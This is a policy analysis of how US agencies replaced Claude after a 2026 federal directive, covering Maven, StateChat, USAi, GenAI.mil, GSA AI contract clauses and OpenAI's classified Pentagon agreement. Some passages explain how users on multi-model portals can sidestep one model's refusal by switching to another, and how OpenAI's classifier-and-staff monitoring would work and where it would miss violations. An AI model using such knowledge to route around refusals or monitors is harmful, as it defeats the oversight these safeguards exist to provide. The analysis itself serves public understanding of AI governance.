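The users had the opposite bias. They would have to rewrite their prompts and learn how a new model behaves, so they had reason to exaggerate both Claude's quality and the difficulty of replacing it. They were also best placed to notice a problem, but their most detailed public comments date from March, before most of them had used the replacements in Maven.

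"No operational impact" is also a loose standard. If analysts needed an extra hour to check each summary but every mission went ahead on time, Palantir could truthfully make that claim, though the Pentagon would have paid for thousands of hours of extra work. A proper test would give the old and new models the same archived reports, for which experts had already agreed on the right answers, then count missed and invented facts and measure the time staff spent on corrections. Michael's remark about comparing the new models with what the department used before suggests the department may have some of these figures.

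No public source gives a number for any part of the switching-cost formula in Maven's case. It is unknown how many workflows Palantir and the military had to rebuild, how many hours they spent, or whether Palantir or the Pentagon paid for those hours. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret because he might have been counting systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10% could have contained the most difficult work.

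The evidence indicates that the Pentagon took months to replace the language model in a system it was using in a war, although installing a new model may have taken only minutes. The forecast of 18 months was far too pessimistic. Because the military kept Claude running until late in the process, it is plausible that commanders noticed little, but the only people who have said so publicly had an interest in saying it.

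It is harder to judge whether Palantir's platform made the change faster. If Michael's dates are right, Maven moved well before the last of the other classified systems, possibly because a platform built for several models reduced the work. But Maven may also have moved sooner because it was the Pentagon's most important AI program, and so probably got the most attention and the best engineers, or because Palantir had a large contract to protect.

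### Relying on one model

Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and said this would be true even without the dispute. He argued that the department should have several models because any one could fall behind its competitors, and the leader may change every month.

This explanation is sound, though it suits Michael because it shifts attention from the government's decision to ban Claude to an earlier purchasing decision. In February 2026, the Pentagon had a good model and a platform that could work with others, but no approved substitute on its classified networks. Had a second model already passed the security reviews, the department could have started moving Maven's workflows at once. It could also have threatened more convincingly during the negotiations to leave Anthropic.

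Demand for alternatives grew quickly after the ban. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defense companies such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. The chief executive of Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, described a "massive increase in demand". He was promoting his own business, but customers seeking this kind of help needed a way through the approval process as well as another model.

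With several models already approved, a unit that had built its Maven workflows around ChatGPT could start moving them to another model the day OpenAI left, without waiting for a security review. It would still have to test and repair each workflow.

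## The State Department's chatbot and the GSA's shared platform

The State Department replaced Claude in its main chatbot within about a week of the February directive, much faster than the Pentagon replaced it in Maven. Other civilian agencies lost access to Claude on the day of the directive, when the GSA removed it from USAi, a platform open to every federal agency.

### StateChat's new model

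StateChat is the State Department's internal chatbot for sensitive but unclassified information. It can translate text and answer questions about the department's foreign affairs manual, according to Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025). Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that StateChat ran on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. By June 2026, it had more than 62,000 users, and staff at 98% of US diplomatic posts had adopted it (MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026)).

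Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* describes an internal document recording the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In it, the department asked staff who had set up custom assistants on Claude to move to another approved model by March 6, five working days after the directive. That deadline was still ahead when the document confirmed that Claude no longer powered StateChat, so the main switch probably took less than a week.

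State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", according to messages in the court record. "Sub" means subcontractor, so the department apparently got at least some of its access to Claude through another company's contract.

The switch to GPT-4.1 moved StateChat's *training cutoff*, the date of the newest material its model learned from, back 13 months, from June 2025 to May 2024. The May 2024 date comes from the internal document and the June 2025 date from an anonymous source. GPT-4.1's training data therefore could not have included the result of the November 2024 US presidential election or the fall of the Assad government in Syria that December. But StateChat can also draw on diplomatic cables and internal reports, according to the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), so GPT-4.1 could use a recent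 cable about Syria if the software added it to the request.

Defense One (2026) said the loss of recent data might be temporary. In August, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could use a better OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, through ChatGPT Enterprise. That product is separate from StateChat, and the State Department does not appear to have said publicly which model StateChat uses now.

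Even a quick switch can be expensive if many people get slightly worse answers. The Technology Modernization Fund projects that StateChat will save nearly 2 million hours of staff time in 2026, worth $94 million. If a weaker model reduced those savings by 5% for three months, the department would lose about 25,000 hours, worth about $1.2 million. The 5% is invented, since nobody has published a comparison of StateChat before and after the change. The projection may also be generous, because the fund helped pay for StateChat.

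### Why a chatbot is easier to switch

People read most of StateChat's output. If a diplomat asks for a summary of a speech and GPT-4.1 returns a list where Claude would have written two paragraphs, the diplomat can still use it. In a system like Maven, other software may process the answer and fail because of a much smaller change. A general chatbot also has few shared prompts for engineers to test, because users write most of the requests themselves and can reword one that doesn't work.

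The State Department had also finished most of the security approval in advance. The playbook describes a roughly year-long process to get StateChat's *authority to operate*, the formal permission to run a system with government data. The department designed the platform underneath StateChat as a shared service for many applications. StateChat already used Microsoft's technology, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so the department, unlike the Pentagon, probably had an approved route to another model before it needed one.

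The playbook also recommends three kinds of tests for each major release of a prototype. Engineers check the software, specialists check the model's accuracy and security, and a group of users tries it on real work. If the department had not already tested GPT-4.1 this way, a week left little time to do so. Some of the speed may therefore have come from accepting a model with less testing than usual.

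Adapting what people had built on the platform was harder. The department left people who had made custom assistants to adapt their instructions to another model themselves. More than 120 projects also used the platform, including tools for managing crises. It is unclear how many of these projects depended on Claude or how long their builders spent on changes. The speed of StateChat's own switch is therefore good evidence about the chatbot but weak evidence about the whole platform.

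The next switch of models could take longer. The department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said in September 2025 that she wanted agents that could act for employees as well as tell them how much leave they had. The playbook now includes plans for systems in which several agents work together to complete complex workflows. If those systems were in place, changing the model would affect actions as well as text.

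### What USAi offers

The State Department built its own platform, but an agency without the money or engineers to build one can use the GSA's. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, USAi opened in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It did not include xAI's Grok. The platform grew out of GSAi, a chatbot the GSA had given its own staff that March.

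USAi's *Partnerships* page lists a chat assistant, a console for tracking how an agency uses AI, and an *application programming interface* (API) that lets an agency's own software send requests to the models. The API handles every developer's models within one framework, so it works as a model gateway.

The GSA chooses the models, and one official called it a "curator of sorts". Before adding a model, it checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well the model answers questions, and has testers try to make it misbehave. Agencies can see the results and compare models on cost, speed and bias. They can then keep using a model on USAi or buy it separately.

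The GSA offered USAi to all civilian agencies and the Pentagon, but its announcements don't give the number of agencies using it. The platform was free for its first year. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies would now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning a charge for the platform plus the cost of the models they use. The GSA is still setting the rates, according to USAi's page, so it isn't yet clear whether small agencies would save money by buying models directly.

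Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at the GSA, argued in October 2026 that the platform is worth paying for because the GSA handles the "boring work" of purchasing and testing. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), he said this spares agencies security approvals that take months. That work is part of the fixed switching cost, and it makes sense for one agency to do it for everyone. The platform therefore makes it easier for agencies to change developers, but they become more dependent on the GSA because an agency that left USAi would have to do the work itself.

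### One decision for many agencies

On February 27, hours after the President's directive, the GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. It also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalog of products with negotiated prices. Eligible state and local governments can also buy from the Schedule, which had more than $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal year 2025, according to the GSA.

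Suspending the models on USAi ended access for everyone who used Claude there. Removing Anthropic from the Schedule closed a common way to buy Claude, but each agency still had to turn off its existing accounts on its own systems.

Suppose a small agency's software uses Claude through USAi to sort public comments on a proposed rule by topic, and its requests start to fail on the evening of February 27. An engineer can change "Claude" to "Gemini" in the settings and have the software running again that night, because the connection, security approval and billing stay the same. The agency still has to check whether Gemini sorts the comments correctly. Without USAi, the agency might have kept Claude for a few more days while its managers decided how to respond, but it might also have had no approved replacement.

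In its announcement, the GSA cited the President's directive and the need for "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". It did not report that Claude had failed any of the platform's tests. The GSA therefore had the power to stop a model's use on USAi, and it used that power to carry out a political decision in which neither Anthropic nor the agencies that relied on Claude had a say.

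After Judge Lin's injunction of March 26, the same arrangement helped Anthropic. On April 3, 35 days after the removal, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement. It said it would offer Claude in its own chatbot, in services for other agencies and on the Schedule, and would continue to allow systems that connect to Anthropic's products. No agency had to negotiate a new contract with Anthropic before Claude could return to the shared platform.

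The GSA's April decision only partly reversed its February decision, which had taken Claude away from every USAi user, including those who wanted to keep it. Users could choose Claude again, but if the small agency had spent March adjusting its prompts for Gemini, switching back would have meant another round of tests and repairs. The GSA also had no power to restore Claude to StateChat, which the State Department controls.

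### Which agencies replaced Claude and which only cut it off

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed what agencies did after the directive and separated agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products from those that had taken only interim steps. The table combines the court's list with press reports of replacements.

| Agency | First response | Known replacement | Court's view |
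|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Told staff to cancel Anthropic's work and changed StateChat's model | GPT-4.1 | Final |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Moved to disable Claude and told staff to look for alternatives | ChatGPT or Gemini | Interim |
| GSA | Suspended Claude on USAi and removed Anthropic from the Schedule | Other models already on USAi | Final |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access | None named | Final |
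| Treasury | Removed Claude within a week | None named | Final |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use | None named | Final |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model | None named | Final |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | None named | Final |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude | None named | Final |
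| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | None named | Interim |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off a website | None named | Interim |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | None named | Interim |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | None named | Interim |

The State Department is the only agency known to have put a new model into a working system of its own. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*, HHS sent its staff to other chatbots, so they had to move their own prompts. Most of the other agencies are known only to have cut off access.

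The agencies with blanks in the table may still have used AI. Lin's case concerned how the government had treated Anthropic, so the agencies had little reason to tell the court what they used instead. Many could get ChatGPT or Gemini under the GSA's discount program, OneGov. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may have had nothing to replace, since it turned down a request to start using a Claude model. For most agencies, the record is good evidence of how fast they could remove Claude, but it contains almost nothing about the cost of replacing it.

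### Who went back to Claude

The evidence that particular agencies returned to Claude after the injunction is uneven.

HHS is one of the clearest cases. It had moved to disable Claude in February, but by late October FedScoop was reporting questions about a contract HHS had awarded to Anthropic without competition. NASA had also ended some access to Claude. It reportedly used Mythos, but Anthropic had released that model for cybersecurity work, so NASA staff may not have regained their ordinary Claude accounts.

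FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cites contract records showing that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through the reseller Carahsoft in May and July. The commission isn't among the agencies Lin described as removing Claude, so it may have been a new or continuing customer. The Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude and that the department first bought it in 2024. These comments show demand but don't establish when access returned. There is no similar public evidence for the State Department, Treasury or the Office of Personnel Management.

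Anthropic's figures suggest that use grew well beyond these few agencies. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. It also reports that weekly users of the government version rose about eightfold after February, and that use by federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic published these figures to promote a new sales agreement, and it did not name the agencies or give the starting numbers. If use started low, a few large customers could account for the twentyfold rise. Still, such growth would be surprising if most civilian agencies had kept Claude blocked.

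Some agencies may have stayed away from Anthropic for political reasons. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Emil Michael posted that the Pentagon still designated the company a supply chain risk. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that such mixed messages could discourage others from doing business with the company for fear that the administration would target them next. An agency's IT chief might reasonably hesitate to rebuild a service around a model that another directive could remove.

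The GSA has since made it less financially risky for agencies to return to Claude. On October 27, eight months after it removed Anthropic, it announced a 40% discount on Claude models with no minimum purchase (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026)). The discount also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Agencies pay only for what they use, so one that tries Claude again can drop it later without wasting a prepaid contract.

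## Government-written terms on GenAI.mil and in a proposed federal contract clause

The Pentagon runs its own multi-model platform, GenAI.mil, and requires developers to accept a clause allowing any lawful use before it adds their models. In March 2026 the GSA proposed similar terms for the contracts other agencies use to buy AI. In both cases the government tried to write the rules on use itself instead of accepting those of a developer or cloud company.

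### The Pentagon's portal

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) called Gemini the first of several models it would offer to all its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The portal has security approval at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so staff can use it to draft a contract or a supply plan but not to analyze classified intelligence.

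GenAI.mil launched abruptly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that a senior Army official and others in the same office wondered whether the pop-up advertising the portal came from hackers. Hegseth then told everyone in the department to log in and use AI every day. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, though the user count may include people who tried the portal once.

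On August 31, the day OpenAI and xAI joined GenAI.mil, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Google had been the portal's only vendor for the previous 265 days.

### How long it took to add ChatGPT and Grok

When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT arrived 203 days after OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that it was coming to the portal. Grok arrived between 212 and 242 days after Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add it to its AI providers, depending on which day in January he made the announcement.

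Neither ChatGPT nor Grok seems to have been on GenAI.mil earlier. The Pentagon's news service describes Gemini as the only choice at the start and the other two as new additions (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). DefenseScoop doesn't mention an earlier trial either, although a small one could have escaped notice. Some Pentagon staff did have ChatGPT elsewhere. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) refers to a separate pilot program with the department's AI office, which may help explain why Axios listed ChatGPT among the models on unclassified military systems in February.

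Disagreement over contract terms probably did not cause the wait, because both companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms by February. The remaining work included security approval, hosting in a government cloud and building a military version of each product. Both products launched on the same day, so one may also have been held for the other.

The same developers' models reached classified systems sooner because the Pentagon was in a hurry to replace Claude there during a war. Staff on GenAI.mil already had Gemini, so adding a second and third model mattered less.

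ChatGPT also launched on the portal with a slightly outdated model, GPT-5.4 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Terra was promised soon. Other agencies could already use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise.

### Three products with separate tools

The official who told Vincent in September that Claude at home was far more productive than government systems also complained that GenAI.mil had no API. Without one, a logistics office could not have its tracking software request a summary of late deliveries automatically every morning. Someone would have to paste the list into ChatGPT and ask for it. The GSA's USAi does have an API.

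The official also said, "I can't build agents," which seems to contradict the Pentagon's publicity. The Pentagon promised "agentic workflows" in its launch announcement, and a Navy photograph from July 23 shows members of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. When GenAI.mil added ChatGPT, users also got custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with saved instructions and documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff could use ChatGPT for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms.

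The most likely explanation is that people use "agent" to mean different things. A sailor can save instructions for checking a travel form and reuse them in the chat window. The official wanted something that could read an inbox and act on what it found, which requires connections to other systems. Perhaps, too, only some users had the agent-building tools.

The lack of an API reduces one obstacle to switching vendors, because users can't build software that depends on it. But the products encourage users to build things inside them. ChatGPT offers projects and custom GPTs, while Grok has workspaces and reusable "playbooks". Someone who has spent a month refining a custom GPT for contract reviews would have to rebuild it as a Grok playbook and test it again. Having several vendors protects the Pentagon from losing all its AI at once, but a unit with 50 custom GPTs can still depend heavily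 on OpenAI.

### The price of entry

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses into a general rule for the department's AI contracts. After that, an official who exempted one developer would have been departing from the Secretary's written policy.

Before OpenAI agreed to the clause, Google and xAI had accepted it and removed some restrictions from their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI took months to decide, partly because its leaders were unsure whether employees would accept the arrangement. Some employees supported it because they didn't want Grok to gain an advantage.

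OpenAI gave up the contractual right to forbid lawful uses but kept the model's ordinary safeguards. Albergotti reported that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, which could still refuse some requests. In its announcement, OpenAI called it a "custom version" with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". These descriptions are compatible if OpenAI customized the hosting and features but left the model's refusals in place. The GenAI.mil terms cover unclassified work, and OpenAI has a separate agreement for classified networks.

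Suppose an officer asks ChatGPT to help design a new type of mine. If the request is lawful, OpenAI can't claim that it breaks the contract, but ChatGPT may still refuse. The officer can then try Grok or Gemini in the same portal. On a multi-model platform, one model's refusal prevents a task only if the other models refuse it too, so each developer's safeguards are weaker on GenAI.mil than they would be if the military had only that developer's model.

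Claude was missing from the portal because Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions, not because Claude lacked security approvals. Albergotti noted in February that Claude, unlike ChatGPT, was cleared for top secret work.

Albergotti also argued that it would be hard for any company to guarantee that the military never misused a tool as general as a language model, and that military officials would be held accountable for the results. The point about enforcement is fair, but a usage policy can still discourage a planned program. Officials can be held accountable only if someone discovers what they did.

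### What the GSA proposed in March

On March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts on the Multiple Award Schedule. The GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has a heading dated February 2026, so the agency may have started writing it before the dispute peaked.

The draft clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have lasted for the length of the contract, so a company could have refused a new contract but not withdrawn permission partway through. The definition of "Government" covered every body entitled to buy through the GSA. Since many state and local governments can use the GSA Schedule, a city police department might have received the same rights as a federal agency.

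The draft also barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. If the clause had applied to commercial Claude, Anthropic's usage policy could not have limited lawful uses, and Anthropic would have had to turn off any monitoring software that blocked requests on policy grounds. Refusals that came from Claude's training could probably have stayed. The clause would therefore have given developers a reason to move their limits from published policies into the model, where they are harder for customers to see. Yet in court, the government was objecting that Anthropic might hide restrictions inside Claude.

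The proposed clause would have overridden any conflicting policies or agreements of the seller or the developer. An agency and a seller could have agreed to change the license for a particular order, so Anthropic could have tried to restore its two restrictions that way, but only with an agency willing to accept them.

Several other provisions concerned how hard it would be to switch AI systems. Sellers had to use open data formats and standard APIs, and provide tools for exporting conversations, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases. Before retiring a model, they had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days to test a major new version alongside the old one. The AI system also had to report which model it had chosen for a request and why, which would have helped agencies that reach models through a gateway.

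Export tools would have reduced the fixed work of moving to another developer. An agency would still have had to test its prompts and agents on the new model, and 30 days is not long for that. Projects in Kim's study often missed deadlines of 60 days or more.

### One sale through a reseller

Resellers had particular trouble with the GSA's March draft because they would have had to promise things only the developer could deliver. The draft would have made the *contractor*, the company that signs with the government, responsible for every *service provider*. A service provider was any company that directly or indirectly supplied, ran or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract.

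Suppose an agency buys Claude from the reseller Carahsoft under the March terms. The agency plans to use phone location records bought from a data broker to identify people who attended protests outside federal buildings. Its lawyers conclude that the project is lawful.

1. The agency places an order under Carahsoft's Schedule contract. Carahsoft is the contractor, and Anthropic is a service provider that has signed nothing with the agency.
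2. Carahsoft grants the agency a license for any lawful purpose. It can't grant rights it doesn't have, so it first needs an equally broad right to resell Claude from Anthropic.
3. Anthropic learns about the project and objects that it breaks the usage policy. Between Carahsoft and the agency, the clause overrides that policy.
4. If Anthropic suspends the agency anyway, Carahsoft is in breach of its contract even though it did nothing wrong. It can recover its losses from Anthropic only if Anthropic had promised not to suspend lawful uses.

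A careful reseller would therefore have asked Anthropic for that promise before selling anything. It would also have needed Anthropic to agree not to train models on the agency's data, to limit human review of that data, and to give notice of important changes. If Anthropic had refused, Carahsoft would have had to accept the risk or stop selling Claude through the Schedule.

This reverses the usual flow-down, because the reseller passes the government's terms up to the developer. The agency would not have needed to negotiate with Anthropic.

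### Objections and later drafts

According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), companies quickly objected to the draft's broad scope, its unlimited license and its ban on foreign AI components, which covered even open-source data and research. They also criticized the GSA for bypassing formal rulemaking. The GSA had planned to add the clause to the Schedule almost immediately, but it postponed the change and extended the comment period to April 3.

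*The Government Wants AI That Cannot Refuse Autonomous Weapons or Mass Surveillance* (Socall, 2026), a campaign page opposing the draft, points to an apparent contradiction. The draft would bar companies from enforcing their own safety policies but require them to tell the government within seven days if a change weakened a model's safeguards. The two rules are consistent if the government wanted to know how a model would behave while deciding for itself how to use it. The page's stronger objection is that "lawful" permits a great deal of surveillance, because agencies can buy records of people's movements without a warrant.

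The GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. It replaced the any-lawful-purpose license with one limited to the work described in the contract or order and to the model's commercially available features. It also dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the ban on foreign components with an instruction to use American models as much as possible. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft set separate terms for the developer, the host, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished product, whereas the earlier draft made the seller answer for every company behind it in the same way.

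The June draft was stricter in one respect, because it required sellers to ensure that the model followed a set of "unbiased AI principles", while the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to follow them. The principles were based on a 2025 executive order and included political neutrality, which a reseller has no practical way to guarantee in a model that another company trained.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, made this argument about the whole clause in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It wrote that most of its members integrate or use language models but don't own them, and that they lack both the technical access and the bargaining power to make a developer comply. It asked the GSA to excuse sellers when a developer refused to change its standard terms. The software trade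 group BSA similarly complained that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to developers. These groups were protecting their members from liability, but the problem was real, as the sale through Carahsoft illustrates.

The coalition also warned that sellers could not stop developers from having people review customers' data. The June draft required automated processing without human review during normal operations. Commercial customers who use Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's marketplace must accept that people may review their prompts. If the same terms applied to a government order, a reseller could not have satisfied both the GSA and Anthropic.

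Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia proposed that obligations should "follow the data, not the model’s authorship", and the GSA moved in that direction.

### The clause that took effect

The GSA issued its final version at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately and that it took effect on October 19. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6, and a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come.

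Will does not mention a return of the any-lawful-purpose license among the changes since June. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had criticized earlier drafts, described the final clause as "really scaled-back". It probably would not have said this if the GSA had restored that license, which was the broadest term.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
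|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | Work described in the contract or order | No reported change |
| Refusals based on company policy | Ban, with no duty to retrain the model | No ban | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, even over terms a user accepts by clicking |
| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
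| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Full compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the company fixes performance problems | Until the company fixes performance problems | At any time |

The final clause also makes sellers use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors and tell the government about a material violation within 72 hours. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that sellers can show compliance with documents such as signed statements from subcontractors. This comes close to what the coalition wanted, but the seller is still responsible for carrying out the clause.

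The new definition of a subcontractor covers companies that process, transmit or handle government data, which could leave out some developers. If Carahsoft sold an older Claude model running on Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS would handle the agency's prompts and Anthropic would never receive them. Carahsoft might then have to pass the clause on to AWS but not to Anthropic. A developer that receives prompts for abuse checks would be covered.

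Some critics still worry about political pressure. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official might still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor, though the official would have less room to do so than before. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI with "Hallelujah".

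### How much control moved to the government

GenAI.mil gave the government a great deal of control. The Pentagon chooses the models, runs the portal, decides which lawful uses to permit, and can remove a model at any time. Google and OpenAI can limit use only through the refusals they train or build into their products, and these matter less when users can easily switch to another model. There is no private platform owner between the Pentagon and the developers that could set its own rules on use.

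The March draft would have done something similar for civilian agencies. Resellers and integrators, standing between the agencies and the developers, would have taken on more responsibility but no more control, because they had to make sure developers complied and could not refuse a lawful use themselves. Palantir's opposition is consistent with this reading, though Palantir and other technology companies also objected to the draft's treatment of open-source AI and its neutrality rules.

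The final clause changes less. The government can suspend a model at any time, run its own tests on it and limit who sees the data. But the permitted uses depend on how an agency describes the work in each order. If the order is for sorting public comments, the license doesn't cover tracking protesters. If the order is broader, Anthropic's usage policy may still apply as long as it doesn't conflict with the clause, but a court might have to decide what counts as a conflict.

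The Pentagon was negotiating with a few developers, each of which wanted access to 3 million potential users, and this may be why it obtained terms that the GSA had to give up. The GSA was writing one rule for every AI seller on the Schedule, including many that had no control over the models they sold. Much of the recorded opposition came from companies further down the supply chain, so the GSA's retreat is weak evidence that developers can resist an any-lawful-use clause.

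### What the law still forbids

An any-lawful-use clause leaves existing legal limits in place. The Fourth Amendment still restricts searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The law of war still prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, regardless of which software selects the targets.

These limits have gaps in the two areas where Anthropic wanted restrictions. Agencies have maintained that the 2018 ruling doesn't apply to location data they buy from brokers. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which seems to cover a list of protesters. But it makes an exception for authorized law enforcement activity, and the agency in the example could argue that it was protecting federal buildings. The main American rule on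 autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive on human judgment in the use of force, which the department can rewrite itself.

The any-lawful-use clause also lets the agency's lawyers judge first whether a use is legal, and a developer that disagrees has to show that they are wrong. Under a usage policy, Anthropic could object to the protest project without proving that it was illegal. Courts, Congress and inspectors general can overrule the agency, but people can rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about. The developer might not know about the surveillance either, because OpenAI's announcement described the data on GenAI.mil as isolated within the government's environment.

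## How much control a developer can keep, from OpenAI's safeguards to open-weight models

On GenAI.mil, OpenAI gave up the right to forbid lawful uses of its model. It says it kept more control on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it planned to run its monitoring software and have its staff work alongside the government. At the other extreme, the Pentagon can run an open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron without involving its developer.

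### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI announced the agreement late on February 27, hours after Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, names three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behavior.

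OpenAI has published only part of the contract. That part allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits:

- **Weapons.** The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". The text also cites the Pentagon's directive of January 25, 2023, which requires testing of such weapons before deployment.
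- **Other high-stakes decisions.** The models may not make decisions that the same laws and policies reserve for a person.
- **Surveillance.** Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and Pentagon rules that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".
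- **Policing.** The Pentagon may use the models for domestic law enforcement only where the law allows, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police.

On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their contract that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. When the Pentagon announced a set of classified AI deals in May, OpenAI said its deal was the one it had announced in March, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fine Day Radio.

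The March language is the most valuable limit OpenAI is known to have obtained. It appears to prohibit tracking protesters with purchased location records, which a ban on unlawful surveillance alone might not. Anthropic had been arguing for protection against this kind of surveillance when the Pentagon designated the company a risk.

### How the safeguards would work

Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, OpenAI planned to stay involved after the Pentagon started using its models. Suppose an analyst at a military command asks ChatGPT to build profiles of 50,000 Americans from location records the command has bought.

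1. The request goes to a model in a classified cloud. OpenAI says it supplies no models without safety training, so the model may refuse.
2. A *classifier*, software trained to recognize a particular kind of content, checks the request and the answer. OpenAI runs the classifiers and can update them. A high score could block the answer or raise an alert.
3. An OpenAI employee with a security clearance looks into the alert and asks the command what the profiles are for.
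4. If the command is breaking the contract, OpenAI can object, tighten the classifier or end the agreement.

OpenAI has described these parts but not exactly how they fit together or who receives an alert. If they work as in this example, the classifiers and staff let OpenAI observe how the Pentagon uses its models, while the classifiers and the model's refusals give it some power to stop a use. OpenAI also keeps a limited power under the contract to forbid uses, but the Pentagon mostly decides what is permitted, because any lawful use is allowed unless one of the limits applies.

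Violations would be hard for the classifiers to detect, since requests rarely reveal their purpose. Suppose the classified networks handle a million requests a day, and 100 of them break the contract. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,090 alerts a day, of which 90 would be real. OpenAI's staff would have to investigate about 12 alerts to find each violation, often by asking military units about secret work.

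Cleared staff could learn things a classifier can't detect, such as why a unit wants a list of names. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* describes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he wanted cleared researchers to track how the technology was used and advise the government on risks. But the government grants clearances and decides which projects each person may see. An OpenAI researcher who discovered a forbidden program could not tell the public, and might not be allowed to tell OpenAI's executives unless they were cleared for it too.

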